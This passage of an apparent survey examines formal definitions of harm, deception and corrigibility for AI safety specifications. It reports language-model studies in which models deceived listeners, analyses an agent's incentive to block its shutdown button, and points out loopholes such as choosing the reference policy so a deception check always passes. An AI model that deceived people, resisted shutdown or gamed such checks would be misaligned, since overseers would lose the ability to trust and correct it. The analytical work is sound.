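H1 alone would be too broad. Some diseases have no lasting cure, so even the best possible operation leaves the patient below full health, but the surgeon has not harmed her. H2 excludes this case because no alternative would have been better. H2 considers every alternative in the model, not only what the agent would otherwise have done. Suppose the Joker sprays tear gas in one of Batman's eyes and would otherwise have sprayed both. Batman is better off than if both eyes had been sprayed, but the Joker could have left him alone, so under H2 the Joker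 harmed him.

H1 distinguishes harm from a mere failure to benefit. Suppose Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so H2 holds. But Robin had no reason to expect them, so his default is having no clubs. H1 therefore fails, and Batman did not harm him. If Batman were instead a professional golfer who had given Robin, his caddy, a new set at the start of every season, the default would be having clubs, and keeping them would harm Robin.

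Suppose Batman decides not to tip a waiter. The equations are the same as in the golf story, and the utilities can be too. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips, most people would treat receiving a tip as the default, so Batman harmed the waiter. In a European country where nobody expects a tip, the default is no tip, so he did not harm the waiter.

### The car and the fence

A self-driving car on a motorway detects a stationary car that it will hit in 8 seconds if it stays on course. Its manufacturer assumes that a driver needs 10 seconds to take over, so the car does not alert its driver, Bob. It steers into the safety fence and injures him. Hitting the stationary car would have injured him far more severely. In this example, the fence injury has a utility of 0.5, the collision 0 and no injury 1, and the default is no injury.

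The manufacturer's model contains two actions, steering into the fence and doing nothing. Steering into the fence pre-empted the collision, much as the heart attack pre-empted the cannonball. If we hold fixed the fact that the car did not hit the other car, and suppose that it had done nothing, Bob is unhurt, so H1 and H2 hold and the car harmed him. With nothing held fixed, however, doing nothing leads to the collision. H3 then requires 0.5 ≤ 0, which is false, so the harm is not strict.

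Bob says he could have swerved around the obstacle if the car had alerted him. If he is right, the model should include a third action, which leaves him unhurt without holding any variables fixed. H3 then holds, because 0.5 ≤ 1.

| Alternative to the fence | Outcome with nothing held fixed | Outcome with "no collision" held fixed | Steering into the fence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 1 | harm, but not strict harm |
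| Alert Bob | 1 | 1 | strict harm |

Beckers and colleagues point out that when an action harms someone without strictly harming them, the alternative would have strictly harmed them. The manufacturer can therefore admit the harm and argue that it was justified. Bob can reject that defence, and the dispute then depends on whether alerting him should count as a possible action and on how well he drives.

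### Fixing the default before a proof

The default matters as much as the list. If d is 0.5 or lower, steering into the fence harms nobody in either model.

Beckers and colleagues regard this flexibility as a merit. People disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending her life, and the definition represents this as a disagreement about the default. In another of their examples, a hospital's AI system overlooks an operable brain tumour and the patient dies. The family compares his death with what a human doctor would probably have achieved. The hospital replies that the system is more accurate than humans overall, so the comparison should be with outcomes possible under a policy of using it. The definition doesn't settle the argument, but it makes clear that the two sides disagree about the default. The paper offers no general method for choosing a default, since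 "reasonable people can disagree".

This is a good reply for a court, which considers one event after it has happened and can hear both sides' models. But a proof covers events that haven't happened yet, so somebody must fix the default and the list of actions in advance for every situation the system might meet. Beckers and colleagues note that d should be a function that gives a default for each context, although one number is enough for their examples. Even in an easy case like tipping, an AI assistant that pays restaurant bills would need a function that accounts for local customs.

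Developers can partly protect themselves by choosing a high default and a long list of actions. Raising the default or adding an action to the list can make a harmless action harmful but not the reverse, as long as the rest of the model stays the same. So a proof that uses the highest default and the longest list anyone has proposed also covers every less demanding choice. But strict choices can rule out far too much. If the default is high enough to include a gift of golf clubs, every refusal to give them is harm. In the two-action car model with a default of 1, doing nothing also harms Bob, because the fence would have been better, so no policy could pass.

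Dalrymple and colleagues call a version of this definition "an appealing starting point" for a safety specification. Their version contains H1 and H2 but not H3, so the car would violate it whatever it did. The car can meet the requirement "never strictly harm the driver" by steering into the fence. But the manufacturer could also produce a correct proof that the car meets this requirement simply by leaving "alert the driver" out of the model.

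### The dispute with Richens and colleagues

Suppose a doctor prescribes a drug, as the guidelines require, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. Beckers and colleagues argue that the obvious default action is to follow the guidelines. Because the doctor did this, the Richens formula gives zero harm, although the doctor clearly harmed the patient. Richens and colleagues answer that "no treatment" is the right default here. They also object to H1, which assumes that nobody at or above the default has been harmed.

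They support this with an example of a theft. Bob has $1. Alice hacks his credit card and steals $K, and a colleague who feels sorry for him gives him $K, so he ends up with $1 again. If his default is $1, H1 fails and the theft does not count as harming him. For the harm to equal the amount stolen, Bob's default would have to be at least $1 + K, so it would depend on how much Alice decided to steal.

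The two groups also disagree about causal paths. To handle pre-emption, Richens and colleagues let the modeller ignore some of the causal paths from an action to its outcome. In one story, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing $2. In another, Alice shoots Bob dead because Eve is about to torture him to death. The two stories have identical equations, but most people think that only the thief harmed Bob. Richens and colleagues get this result by ignoring the path through Eve in the first story and including it in the second. Beckers and colleagues fairly object that a modeller who can choose paths freely can tailor the result, but their own definition needs a similar choice. With Bob's original state as the default, both stories count as harm but not strict harm, like the fence example. To distinguish them, the modeller has to lower the default in the second story to a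 painless death.

In the strongest counterexample, a soldier is drowning and his officer could swim out to rescue him. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. The soldier would have died either way, so it seems wrong to say that the officer harmed him. But the first sharpshooter did not fire. If we hold that fixed and suppose the officer swims out, the soldier lives, so H2 holds. The default must be better than death, because otherwise the sharpshooter who killed the soldier did not harm him either. H1 therefore holds too, and by the definition the officer harmed the soldier. Moving to strict harm doesn't help, because H3 allows ties. If H3 ruled out ties, the officer's choice would no longer count as strict harm, but neither would Batman's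 heart attack.

Another counterexample does not depend on holding any facts fixed. Alice decides not to give Bob her golf club. She does not know that Eve plans to rob him and would be deterred if he had a club. Eve's robbery must count as harm, so Bob's default has to be better than being robbed. But then Alice also harmed him by not giving him the club. Richens and colleagues avoid this by making "Alice keeps her club" the default action. The problem is serious for a specification because the same AI system might be able to act as either Alice or Eve did. A default high enough to stop it from robbing Bob would also require it to give him a golf club whenever a robber was nearby.

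### Measuring the amount of harm

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, turn the definition into a quantity. If X = x rather than X = x′ causes o rather than o′, the harm relative to that alternative is

max{0, min(d, U(o′)) − U(o)}

and the harm the action causes is the largest such figure over all alternatives. The minimum means that an outcome counts as harm only to the extent that it falls short of both the default and what was achievable. Suppose custom requires a $20 tip, but the customer has only $5 in cash and no other way to tip. A tip of $5 does no harm, and a tip of $1 does $4 worth.

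The paper leaves H3 out of this formula because it rarely makes a difference, but it does in the car example. In the two-action model, steering into the fence causes harm of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, since the comparison is with no injury. Doing nothing causes harm of 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, since the comparison is with the fence. The formula therefore treats a mild injury and a severe one as equally harmful. If the fence injury had a utility of 0.4, the harm would be 0.6 for steering into the fence and 0.4 for doing nothing, and a system told to minimise harm would drive into the stationary car. Beckers and colleagues mention a strict version, in which the harm is zero whenever H3 fails. With the same utility, this version gives zero for the fence and 0.4 for doing nothing, which is the right order. A specification based on amounts of harm would therefore need the strict version.

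Averaging harm over contexts gives expected harm. For the two treatments in the previous section, each of which saves 80 per cent of patients, the results differ from those of the Richens formula. Beckers and colleagues set the default at being cured and treat the effects of the two treatments and of no treatment as independent. Under these assumptions, the expected harm of no treatment is 46 per cent.

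| Option | Harm compared with no treatment only | Harm compared with all the options |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0% | 46% |
| Treatment 1 | 0% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 10% | 20% |

Treatment 1 leaves 20 per cent of patients to die. Four-fifths of them would have lived on treatment 2, so treatment 1 harms 16 per cent of all patients. It does not harm the other 4 per cent, who would have died whatever the doctor did. Treatment 2 would harm them, because the drug would kill them before the disease could. The definition therefore distinguishes killing from failing to save, even for patients with no chance of survival.

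Beckers and colleagues object to using no treatment as the default, because a doctor who treated nobody would harm nobody and so would seem to do better than one who used treatment 2. This is true if the only aim is to minimise harm, but the agent that Richens and colleagues propose also values survival, and it prefers treatment 2 to no treatment unless its harm aversion λ is above 3. Richens and colleagues object that the rival method compares each patient's result with the best option for that patient, which the doctor usually can't know. By that method, if someone invented a drug that cured everybody, the harm from treatment 1 would rise from 16 to 20 per cent, although its effect on patients had not changed. Medical researchers normally measure a drug's harms against a control group.

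The choice of default matters even more when harm is added up across people. Beckers and colleagues consider a hospital that could kill Billy, a healthy passer-by, and use his organs to save five patients. They set everyone's default as continuing in their current state of health, and conclude that killing Billy harms him while sparing him harms nobody. That conclusion holds only if the patients' "current state" includes dying of their illnesses. If their default is being alive, as it was for Batman, sparing Billy harms five people and killing him harms one.

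The paper also allows modellers to replace probabilities with weights that reflect how people react to risk. In its example, a driverless car has a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash per trip at the speed limit and a one-in-two-million chance at 80 per cent of the limit. Most people prefer the faster car, and the formula also ranks it higher if it treats a one-in-two-million chance as zero. That may describe how people choose, but it would be a poor specification, because over a billion trips the faster policy would kill about 1,000 people and the slower one about 500. Beckers and colleagues accept that policymakers must decide how far the weights should follow people's actual reactions. Their method for protecting groups adds a penalty α if the average harm to some group exceeds the general average by β, so somebody must also choose both numbers and list the groups.

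### The cost of computing it

To test AC2, a computer may have to try every set of variables that could be held fixed. With 20 variables there are about a million sets, and with 60 about a billion billion. Beckers and colleagues prove that deciding whether an action caused harm is DP-complete. DP problems combine an "is there an example?" question with an "is there no example?" question, which here come from AC2 and AC3. Computing the amount of harm is complete for a related class, FP^NP[log n]. It can be done by answering a series of yes-or-no questions. Each question may be very hard, but the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. All known algorithms for either problem take exponential time in the worst case.

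Beckers and colleagues don't expect this to matter much in practice, because models of harm usually have few variables with few values, and the but-for test is quick and often sufficient. Richens and colleagues reply that even their simple model of drug doses has a continuous range of actions and outcomes, and that most machine learning problems are far larger. Verification is also harder because these results concern a single context, while a specification has to hold in all of them.

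*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) cites Beckers and colleagues for its "causal harm gap". The gap is the expected chance, calculated from an AI system's internal model, that a decision would have turned out badly in a case where a baseline decision turned out well. This is much easier to compute than the original definition, but it loses what was distinctive about it. The gap holds nothing fixed, so Batman's heart attack would not count as harm.

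### Whether to keep the concept

Bradley concluded from such puzzles that harm is "a Frankensteinian jumble" and that philosophers should replace it with better-behaved notions. Beckers and colleagues answer that lawmakers already use the word. The draft of the European Union's AI Act contained more than 25 references to "harm" or "harmful", and the European Commission reported that stakeholders wanted a definition. They add that automated systems, unlike people, have no informal understanding of harm to guide them. These points show why a definition would be useful, but not that the word refers to a single concept. Beckers and colleagues themselves define both harm and strict harm, and Richens and colleagues define both total harm and harm along chosen paths.

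Other philosophers are still trying to repair the concept. *What it means for an event to harm* (2024) defends a causal account, on which an event harms a person if it causes them to be worse off, and combines it with a historical baseline. Such a baseline is normally the person's own earlier condition. In its simplest form, the modeller would not have to choose a default, and Robin would correctly count as unharmed in the golf clubs example, since he is no worse off than he was before. But the American waiter who gets no tip would also count as unharmed, for the same reason.

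## Deception as intentionally causing a false belief

Unlike the two accounts of harm, an account of deception can hardly leave out what the agent believed or wanted, because the same false statement may be a lie or an honest mistake. James Edwin Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition: to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false.

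Unlike deception, lying requires a statement and does not require anyone to believe it. A householder can deceive a thief without saying anything, by packing a suitcase so that the thief thinks the house is about to be empty. A true statement can also deceive. In one of Mahon's examples, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She truthfully answers that Valentino has had glandular fever for two weeks, but she had a date with him the night before. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner lies to his guards without deceiving them about where his comrade is. He says the comrade is hiding in the cemetery, which he believes is false, but the guards find the comrade there.

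Philosophers dispute almost every part of the traditional definition. Suppose Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is, and the bridge is dangerous. Thomas Carson's definition counts this as deception, because it requires only that the deceiver does not believe the claim, not that he believes it is false. Several philosophers add that a person can deceive someone by sustaining a false belief that she would otherwise have lost. Chisholm and Feehan also count preventing someone from learning a truth and allowing a false belief to continue, and they accept that deception can be accidental. Mahon objects that keeping people ignorant is different from making them mistaken. Many others insist that deception is always intentional and call the accidental cases "misleading."

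### Belief and intention as patterns of behaviour

Logicians write such definitions with special symbols for "believes" and "intends". *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (2016) reviews several of them and criticises one for not stating that the deception succeeded. The bigger problem for a verifier is that the symbols take belief and intention as given, but neither is labelled in a neural network.

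*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) uses definitions from earlier work by Ward and others that refer only to how agents behave. The definitions are stated for structural causal games. These are structural causal models in which some variables are agents' decisions, others are their utilities, and the rest are determined by chance. Arrows show which variables affect which, and what each agent can observe before it decides. The values of the chance variables (the "setting") and the agents' policies together determine everything that happens.

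An agent *believes* a proposition φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false. An agent *intentionally causes* an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing its policy over an alternative, called the reference policy. To test this, we guarantee the outcome and check whether the agent would then do just as well with the reference policy.

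A signaller deceives a target about φ if three conditions hold:

- **Influence.** The signaller intentionally causes the target's decision.
- **Error.** The target believes φ, and φ is false.
- **Insincerity.** The signaller does not believe φ.

### The war game

In the first of two games that Sahbane and colleagues built, the signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1. It observes its type, then either defends or retreats. The target sees only that choice, then either attacks or holds back. The target earns 1 if it attacks a weak signaller or leaves a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. The signaller earns 2 if the target holds back, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

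Suppose the target attacks whenever it sees a retreat and never otherwise. The signaller's payoffs are then:

| The signaller is | Probability | Payoff if it defends | Payoff if it retreats |
|---|---|---|---|
| strong | 0.9 | 3 | 0 |
| weak | 0.1 | 2 | 1 |

An honest signaller, which defends when strong and retreats when weak, averages 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. A signaller that always defends averages 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9. The target's best policy is still to leave defenders alone, since nine in ten of them are strong. Neither side can gain by changing only its own policy, so the two policies form a Nash equilibrium.

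Now take a case where the signaller is weak, and let φ be "the signaller is strong".

The influence condition holds. If we guarantee that the target will not attack, the honest policy earns 3 whatever the signaller's type, while always defending still earns 2.9. The signaller would then prefer honesty, so its reason for always defending was to prevent an attack.

The error condition is also met. The target does not attack, which is what it would do if it had seen that the signaller was strong, but it would have attacked if it had seen that the signaller was weak. It therefore believes φ, which is false.

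The signaller believes φ only if it would act differently on observing that φ is false. It defends either way, so it does not believe φ, and the insincerity condition holds. The signaller deceives the target. When the signaller is strong, however, φ is true, so there is no deception.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give the test for intention in full. An agent that follows policy π intends the outcomes Y in the settings W if, for some reference policy π̂,

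E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with Y fixed in the settings W at the values it takes under π]

and no smaller choice of outcomes and settings would do. In the war game it is enough to guarantee "no attack" when the signaller is weak, which gives 2.9 ≤ 3. A strong signaller therefore does not intend to prevent an attack by defending, since the honest policy would have prevented it as well.

### The weak signaller's missing belief

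By the same test, the weak signaller does not believe that it is weak, although it has just observed this. It would have acted the same way if it had seen that it was strong, so it has no belief about its strength either way. When Sahbane and colleagues work through the example, they write that the signaller does not believe it is weak, although the condition in their definition is that it does not believe it is strong. Both statements are true under the definition, so this kind of belief has little to do with knowledge.

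The example still counts as deception because the insincerity condition, following Carson, requires only that the deceiver not believe φ. Under the traditional wording, the signaller would have to believe that φ was false, and the war game would contain no deception.

Behavioural belief is closer to "acts on" than to "knows". If the model included another decision for the weak signaller, such as whether to send its wounded away in secret, the signaller would probably act on its knowledge there. So whether an agent has a belief depends partly on which decisions the modeller includes. This is a weakness in a safety specification, because an AI system will often hide a fact by behaving exactly as it would if the fact were not true.

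### Checking for deception and preventing it

Sahbane and colleagues turned the definition into a program. It takes a game, the agents' policies, a reference policy and a proposition φ, checks every possible setting, and reports deception if all three conditions hold in any of them. Because the check is exhaustive, its result is always correct for the given game. But someone has to supply φ, and a policy that passes for one proposition may fail for another. Five yes-or-no facts can be combined into more than four billion logically distinct propositions.

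They then compared two ways to train a signaller that does not deceive. The first, path-specific objectives, removes the arrow from the signaller's decision to the target's decision during training. In the war game, the signaller then learns only from the payoff for choosing the action that suits its type, so it learns to be honest.

The second, shielding, leaves the arrow in place and starts from a reference policy already known to be safe. Whenever training finds the best available policy, the program checks it for deception against the current reference. If the policy passes, it becomes the new reference. Otherwise, the program rejects it.

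A second game shows the difference. The signaller sees a number X, which is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the target guesses it after hearing the signaller's report. The signaller earns something when the guess is right. But one time in ten, when a variable Y is 1, it would earn more if the target guessed the next number up (counting 0 as the number after 2). A deceptive signaller reports the next number when Y is 1 and the true number otherwise. The target still does best to trust the reports, because they are true 90 per cent of the time and a blind guess would be right only a third of the time.

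Here the deceiver does count as believing the truth, because its reports, though false, vary with the number it sees. If X is 0 and Y is 1, it reports 1, and it would have reported something else if it had seen a different number. The weak signaller's defence, by contrast, doesn't vary with anything.

| Training method | War game | Guessing game |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | Deceptive, highest payoff | Deceptive, highest payoff |
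| Path-specific objectives | Not deceptive, best honest payoff | Not deceptive, but learns nothing |
| Shielding | Not deceptive, best honest payoff | Not deceptive, best honest payoff |

Removing the path fails in the guessing game because the signaller can earn something only by influencing the target. An agent trained this way can't deceive anyone, but it also can't learn to teach, persuade or coordinate. That would be a serious limitation for an AI assistant, whose job is to influence what people think and do.

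Sahbane and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept. Each game has one step, and its best policies can be found by hand. The target's policy stays fixed while the signaller trains. Checking every setting may become intractable in realistic problems, so they suggest sampling settings instead, but sampling can miss rare deceptions. Shielding also needs a safe starting policy, and nobody knows whether it reliably reaches good policies.

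### True statements, silence and side effects

The definition covers misleading truths because it does not depend on whether a signal is true. The signal need not even be a statement, as with "Defend". Mary's answer counts as deception if it leads John to act as though she had not seen Valentino and she gave it for that reason.

Silence can be one of the options in a decision, and the war game already contains something very similar. A signaller that always defends gives the target no information, so the target remains 90 per cent sure that the signaller is strong. By defending, a weak signaller withholds the retreat that would have corrected the target. A house seller who never mentions leaks is in the same position in a town where nine roofs in ten are sound.

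The silent seller deceives anyone who buys a leaking house if the reference policy is to disclose leaks. If the reference policy is silence, he deceives nobody, because a policy needs no guarantee to be as good as itself. The choice of reference policy therefore determines whether he had a duty to speak, a question philosophers leave open. It also gives developers the same loophole as the default action in the Richens formula, because any system passes the check if its own current policy is the reference.

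The three conditions also do not require any connection between the target's false belief and what the signaller did. Suppose a car dealer offers a discount that persuades a customer to buy a car he would not have bought at full price. A friend has wrongly told the customer that the car has had only one owner, and he would not buy it at any price if he knew the truth. The dealer has never looked into the car's history and would offer the discount regardless. The dealer intentionally caused the purchase, and the customer has a false belief that the dealer does not share. The definition therefore implies that the dealer deceived the customer, although he only cut the price.

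Requiring that the customer would not have had the false belief under the reference policy does not solve the problem. Without the discount, the customer walks away whatever the car's history, so by the behavioural test he has no belief about it. The discount counts as causing the belief only because it gives him a decision that depends on that belief. A better repair would need a notion of belief that doesn't depend on which decision the customer faces.

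Causing a false belief is not deception if the agent foresees the belief but does not intend it. In an example from Ward and colleagues, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would have no reason to start the fire if the payout were guaranteed, but he would still start it if only the loss of the car were guaranteed, so he intends the payout and not the loss. If a neighbour sees the smoke, wrongly concludes that a wildfire is coming, and flees, Bob has not deceived her even if he foresaw this, because he has no interest in whether she flees.

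That fits ordinary usage, but it is a lenient rule for software. A news feed designed to maximise clicks might promote a false rumour about a vaccine because the rumour attracts them. Whether readers then refuse the vaccine makes no difference to that objective, so under this definition the feed does not deceive those who do refuse it about the vaccine. Ward and colleagues note a broader legal notion, indirect intent, which also covers side effects that are almost certain. Under it, someone who blows up a plane for the insurance intends the passengers' deaths. Ward and colleagues chose the narrower notion because it captures the reasons an agent acts. A safety specification should probably use the broader one, since a system that predictably leaves people with false beliefs is a problem whatever its reasons.

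### Idle beliefs and sincere falsehoods

Suppose someone convinces a friend that Riga is the capital of Estonia. If no decision in the model depends on this, then under the definition the friend has no belief about it and has not been deceived. If the model also includes a pub quiz in which the friend's answer depends on it, the same act counts as deception.

Some definitions also tie deception to decisions. *Formalizing Deception*, a forum post, counts an observation as deceptive exactly when it makes a wrong decision more likely, so a lie that happened to push someone towards the right choice would not count. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) measures the damage from a false belief as the victim's regret, which is the gap between the victim's choice and the choice of a more sophisticated reasoner who sees through the deceiver. *Defining Deception in Decision Making* (Abdulhai, Carroll and colleagues, 2024)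 also proposes a theory based on regret, which grades deception by beliefs, actions and utility. These measures are useful for ranking deceptions by how much damage they do. But years can pass before anyone acts on a false belief about, for example, where a backup is stored, and a model that ends before then will miss the deception.

On the traditional view, speakers who have come to believe their own falsehoods do not meet the insincerity condition, so they do not deceive. The behavioural test counts some of them as deceivers. For example, two sales assistants might both be convinced that a food supplement works when it doesn't. The first would stop recommending the supplement if it saw a failed trial, while the second would carry on. If recommending is the only decision in the model, the first believes the claim under this test and does not deceive its customers. The second counts as having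 no belief about whether the supplement works, so it deceives them, like Michael with the bridge.

It seems right that the check catches the second assistant, whose recommendations did not depend on the truth. The first case is harder to dismiss than it looks, because training that rewards sales may well produce a system that sincerely believes whatever helps it sell, and that system would pass the check.

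### Definitions based on effects

Many AI researchers drop the requirement of intention. In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) define deception as systematically causing false beliefs while pursuing some goal other than truth. A later survey with the same main title (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives a more formal definition, taken from the study of animal signals. A signal is deceptive if the receiver's response benefits or could benefit the signaller, the response is rational given what the receiver believes, and that belief differs from the signaller's own.

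The last condition compares the receiver's belief with the signaller's, so a case can count as deception even if the receiver's belief is true. Sartre's prisoner meets every condition. The guards searched the cemetery, which was rational given what he had told them, he gained his freedom, and he did not believe what they believed. Under the causal-game definition this is not deception, because the guards made no error. The survey's answer has some merit for a safety specification, since a system that tried to mislead its overseers and told them the truth by accident is still dangerous. But the survey's definition doesn't avoid mental states as fully as Chen and colleagues suggest, because applying it still requires finding out what the signaller believes and what benefits it.

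A definition of deception can leave out the signaller's mind. In *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025), a policy is deceptive if an observer draws the wrong conclusion about the system's goals. One variety, "equivocal" deception, requires only that the observer finds the real goals and some false ones equally likely. This condition is easy to check given a model of the observer, but it would also count a system as deceptive if its behaviour was merely hard to read.

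Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, measure how far a conversation moves the listener's beliefs from the truth. Let f be a list of facts, each 1 if true and 0 if false, and let b be the list of probabilities that the listener gives them. After n utterances by the speaker, the "belief misalignment" is

R = (‖f − bₙ‖ − ‖f − b₀‖) / n

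where b₀ is what the listener believed at the start, bₙ is what she believes at the end, and the bars mean that we add up the gaps between the two lists. The formula contains nothing about what the speaker believed or wanted, so an honest mistake scores the same as a lie.

True claims can also offset lies in the sum. Suppose a buyer thinks it 50 per cent likely that a house has a garage, which it doesn't, and 50 per cent likely that it is near a school, which it is. The total gap between belief and truth is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The seller claims both, and the buyer becomes 90 per cent sure of each. The total gap is now 0.9 + 0.1 = 1, so the score is zero, even though the seller has lied about the garage and the buyer believes him.

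In the war game, this measure gives a different result from the causal-game definition. A target that understands the signaller's policy learns nothing from seeing a defence, so the score is zero. The measure therefore misses deception that works by leaving an existing error uncorrected. However, Abdulhai and colleagues model listeners as naive, meaning that they think whatever the speaker tells them is very likely to be true. If a naive target reads a defence as a claim to be strong and thinks such claims are 95 per cent reliable, its confidence that a weak signaller is strong rises from 90 to about 99 per cent, giving a score of 0.09. Whether the signaller counts as deceptive under this measure therefore depends on how gullible the modeller assumes the target is.

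### Language models

Researchers disagree about whether language models have beliefs or intentions, but the behavioural tests can be applied without settling that question. Ward and colleagues tried theirs on OpenAI's GPT-4. They gave the model a scenario, then added a line to the prompt guaranteeing some outcome, and checked whether the reply changed. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Because the reply changed once help was guaranteed, the model had, by the definition, intended its first reply to get him emergency help.

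In another test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive into English. It refused when the user added that he already knew how to make the explosive. Read literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognised what the text was until the user named the explosive, or that naming it may have led the model to give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful.

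Either way, the added line did more than guarantee an outcome. In a causal game, we can set one variable and leave everything else alone, but we can only tell a language model that the variable has been set, and it may draw other conclusions from being told. The test for belief has the same weakness, because it depends on what the model would do if it "observed" that φ was false. Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural and internal notions of intention coincide for an agent that adapts optimally to every change in its environment and changes its policy only for a strict gain. They say it is unclear how far this description fits a language model.

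Other researchers treat a model's written reasoning as a record of what it believes and intends. Chen and colleagues doubt that this reasoning amounts to real intention, and propose three signs that anyone can observe from outside. A false statement is strategic if it becomes more likely when it benefits the system, if it recurs reliably in similar situations, and if experiments show that it changes what the receiver believes and does. An invented reference that appears whenever a model lacks a real one is an ordinary error. If invented references become more common when users reward them, and users rely on them, they count as deception. (Reading beliefs directly from a network's internal activity is a separate line of work, covered later.)

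Abdulhai and colleagues ran the largest of these studies on dialogue. They had eight language models, all from 2024 or earlier, play a house seller, a nutritionist, a charity fundraiser and a party to a negotiation. A second model played the listener, and the researchers used a model to estimate the listener's beliefs as the conversation went on. The disputed beliefs are now the listener's rather than the speaker's, which is an improvement because a human could play the listener and answer questions about what they believe.

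They also asked 20 people to rate 60 of the dialogues for deceptiveness. Belief misalignment had the highest correlation with these ratings:

| Measure | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | 0.79 |
| Size of the change in the listener's beliefs, in any direction | 0.74 |
| Share of utterances that a judge model calls deceptive | 0.67 |
| Share of utterances that a judge model calls false | 0.61 |
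| Judge model's rating of deceptiveness from 1 to 5 | 0.58 |

The lead over the runner-up is too small to mean much with 60 dialogues. The runner-up did surprisingly well, given that it counts a listener who learns the truth as deceived. Most likely, speakers in these scenarios rarely changed the listener's beliefs much except by misleading her.

The models deceived in about 26 per cent of their turns without being told to. This figure matches the average of the judge model's verdicts, not the belief measure. Training models to follow instructions, which developers expect to make them more honest, had mixed effects. On the belief measure, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, it cut one model's score as a nutritionist from 0.44 to 0.13 but raised a larger model's score as a house seller from 0.20 to 0.67. Telling the larger model to be truthful didn't help, as it scored 0.75 with that instruction.

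Finally, Abdulhai and colleagues trained a small model with belief misalignment as a penalty. Its belief misalignment as a house seller was 0.11, 78 per cent below the 0.49 of the standard instruction-trained version. The average task reward also fell, from 0.53 to 0.40, or about a quarter, though they report no significant sacrifice in performance. Some of that loss may come from honesty itself, as in the war game, where the honest signaller earns 2.8 instead of 2.9. The training also rewarded the model for its effect on a simulated listener's estimated beliefs, so a model that learned to say true things about the school whenever it lied about the garage would have scored well.

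## Corrigibility through indifference to the shutdown button

An AI system with a goal usually has a reason to stay switched on, because it can do more for the goal while it is running. It may therefore have a reason to deceive anyone who might switch it off. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) prefer designing a system that never has this incentive to penalising deception using a formal definition of it. Under a penalty, the system would still gain by misleading people, so it would search for ways to influence their beliefs that the definition doesn't cover. They compare the penalty to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread.

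### The demands

"Corrigibility" lists four informal requirements for a corrigible system. The system should tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It should not try to manipulate or deceive them. It should tend to repair safety measures that break, or at least report the breakage. It should preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

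To study the problem in miniature, they consider an agent that maximises expected utility and has a shutdown button. The programmers have written a normal utility function U_N, which is their first attempt to describe what they want and may be wrong. They also have a function U_S that rewards shutting down. The task is to combine the two into a single utility function U that meets five desiderata:

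1. U gives the agent an incentive to shut down if somebody presses the button.
2. U gives it no incentive to prevent a press.
3. U gives it no incentive to press the button itself or to cause a press in some other way.
4. U gives it an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises U_N.

Researchers still measure new proposals against this list. Nayebi (2026) uses it to define corrigibility in a workshop paper. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presents a method meant to satisfy the first three desiderata and the last for any goal. An extension is meant to satisfy the fourth.

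The third demand is the most disputed. Soares and colleagues worry that an agent which gains from shutdown but can't reach its own button might do damage to get somebody to press it. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) argues that this problem is less serious than it looks and recommends building systems whose goal is to shut down, so that a system that learned to escape human control would switch itself off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the third demand, arguing that an agent might do well to encourage shutdown when its own actions would lead to catastrophe.

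### The correction term

In the model, the agent takes a first action a₁, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent takes a second action a₂. Suppose the agent gets a utility of 10 from continuing and 0 from shutting down, and the chance of a press is 0.4. The agent can use its first action to block the button, which lowers its utility by 1. Its expected utility is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 if it leaves the button alone and 10 − 1 = 9 if it blocks the button, so it blocks the button.

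The simplest remedy is to make shutting down worth 10 as well. This works only while continuing is worth about 10. If luck raises the value of continuing to 20, leaving the button alone brings 16 (0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 10), while blocking it brings 19. A reward for shutdown that is too high gives the agent a reason to cause a press. Soares and colleagues prove that if the agent can change the chance of a press at some loss of value, any reward far enough below or above the right value leads to one of these failures.

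Utility indifference, a technique devised by their co-author Stuart Armstrong, recalculates the compensation as circumstances change:

U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a₁) if somebody presses it

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁]

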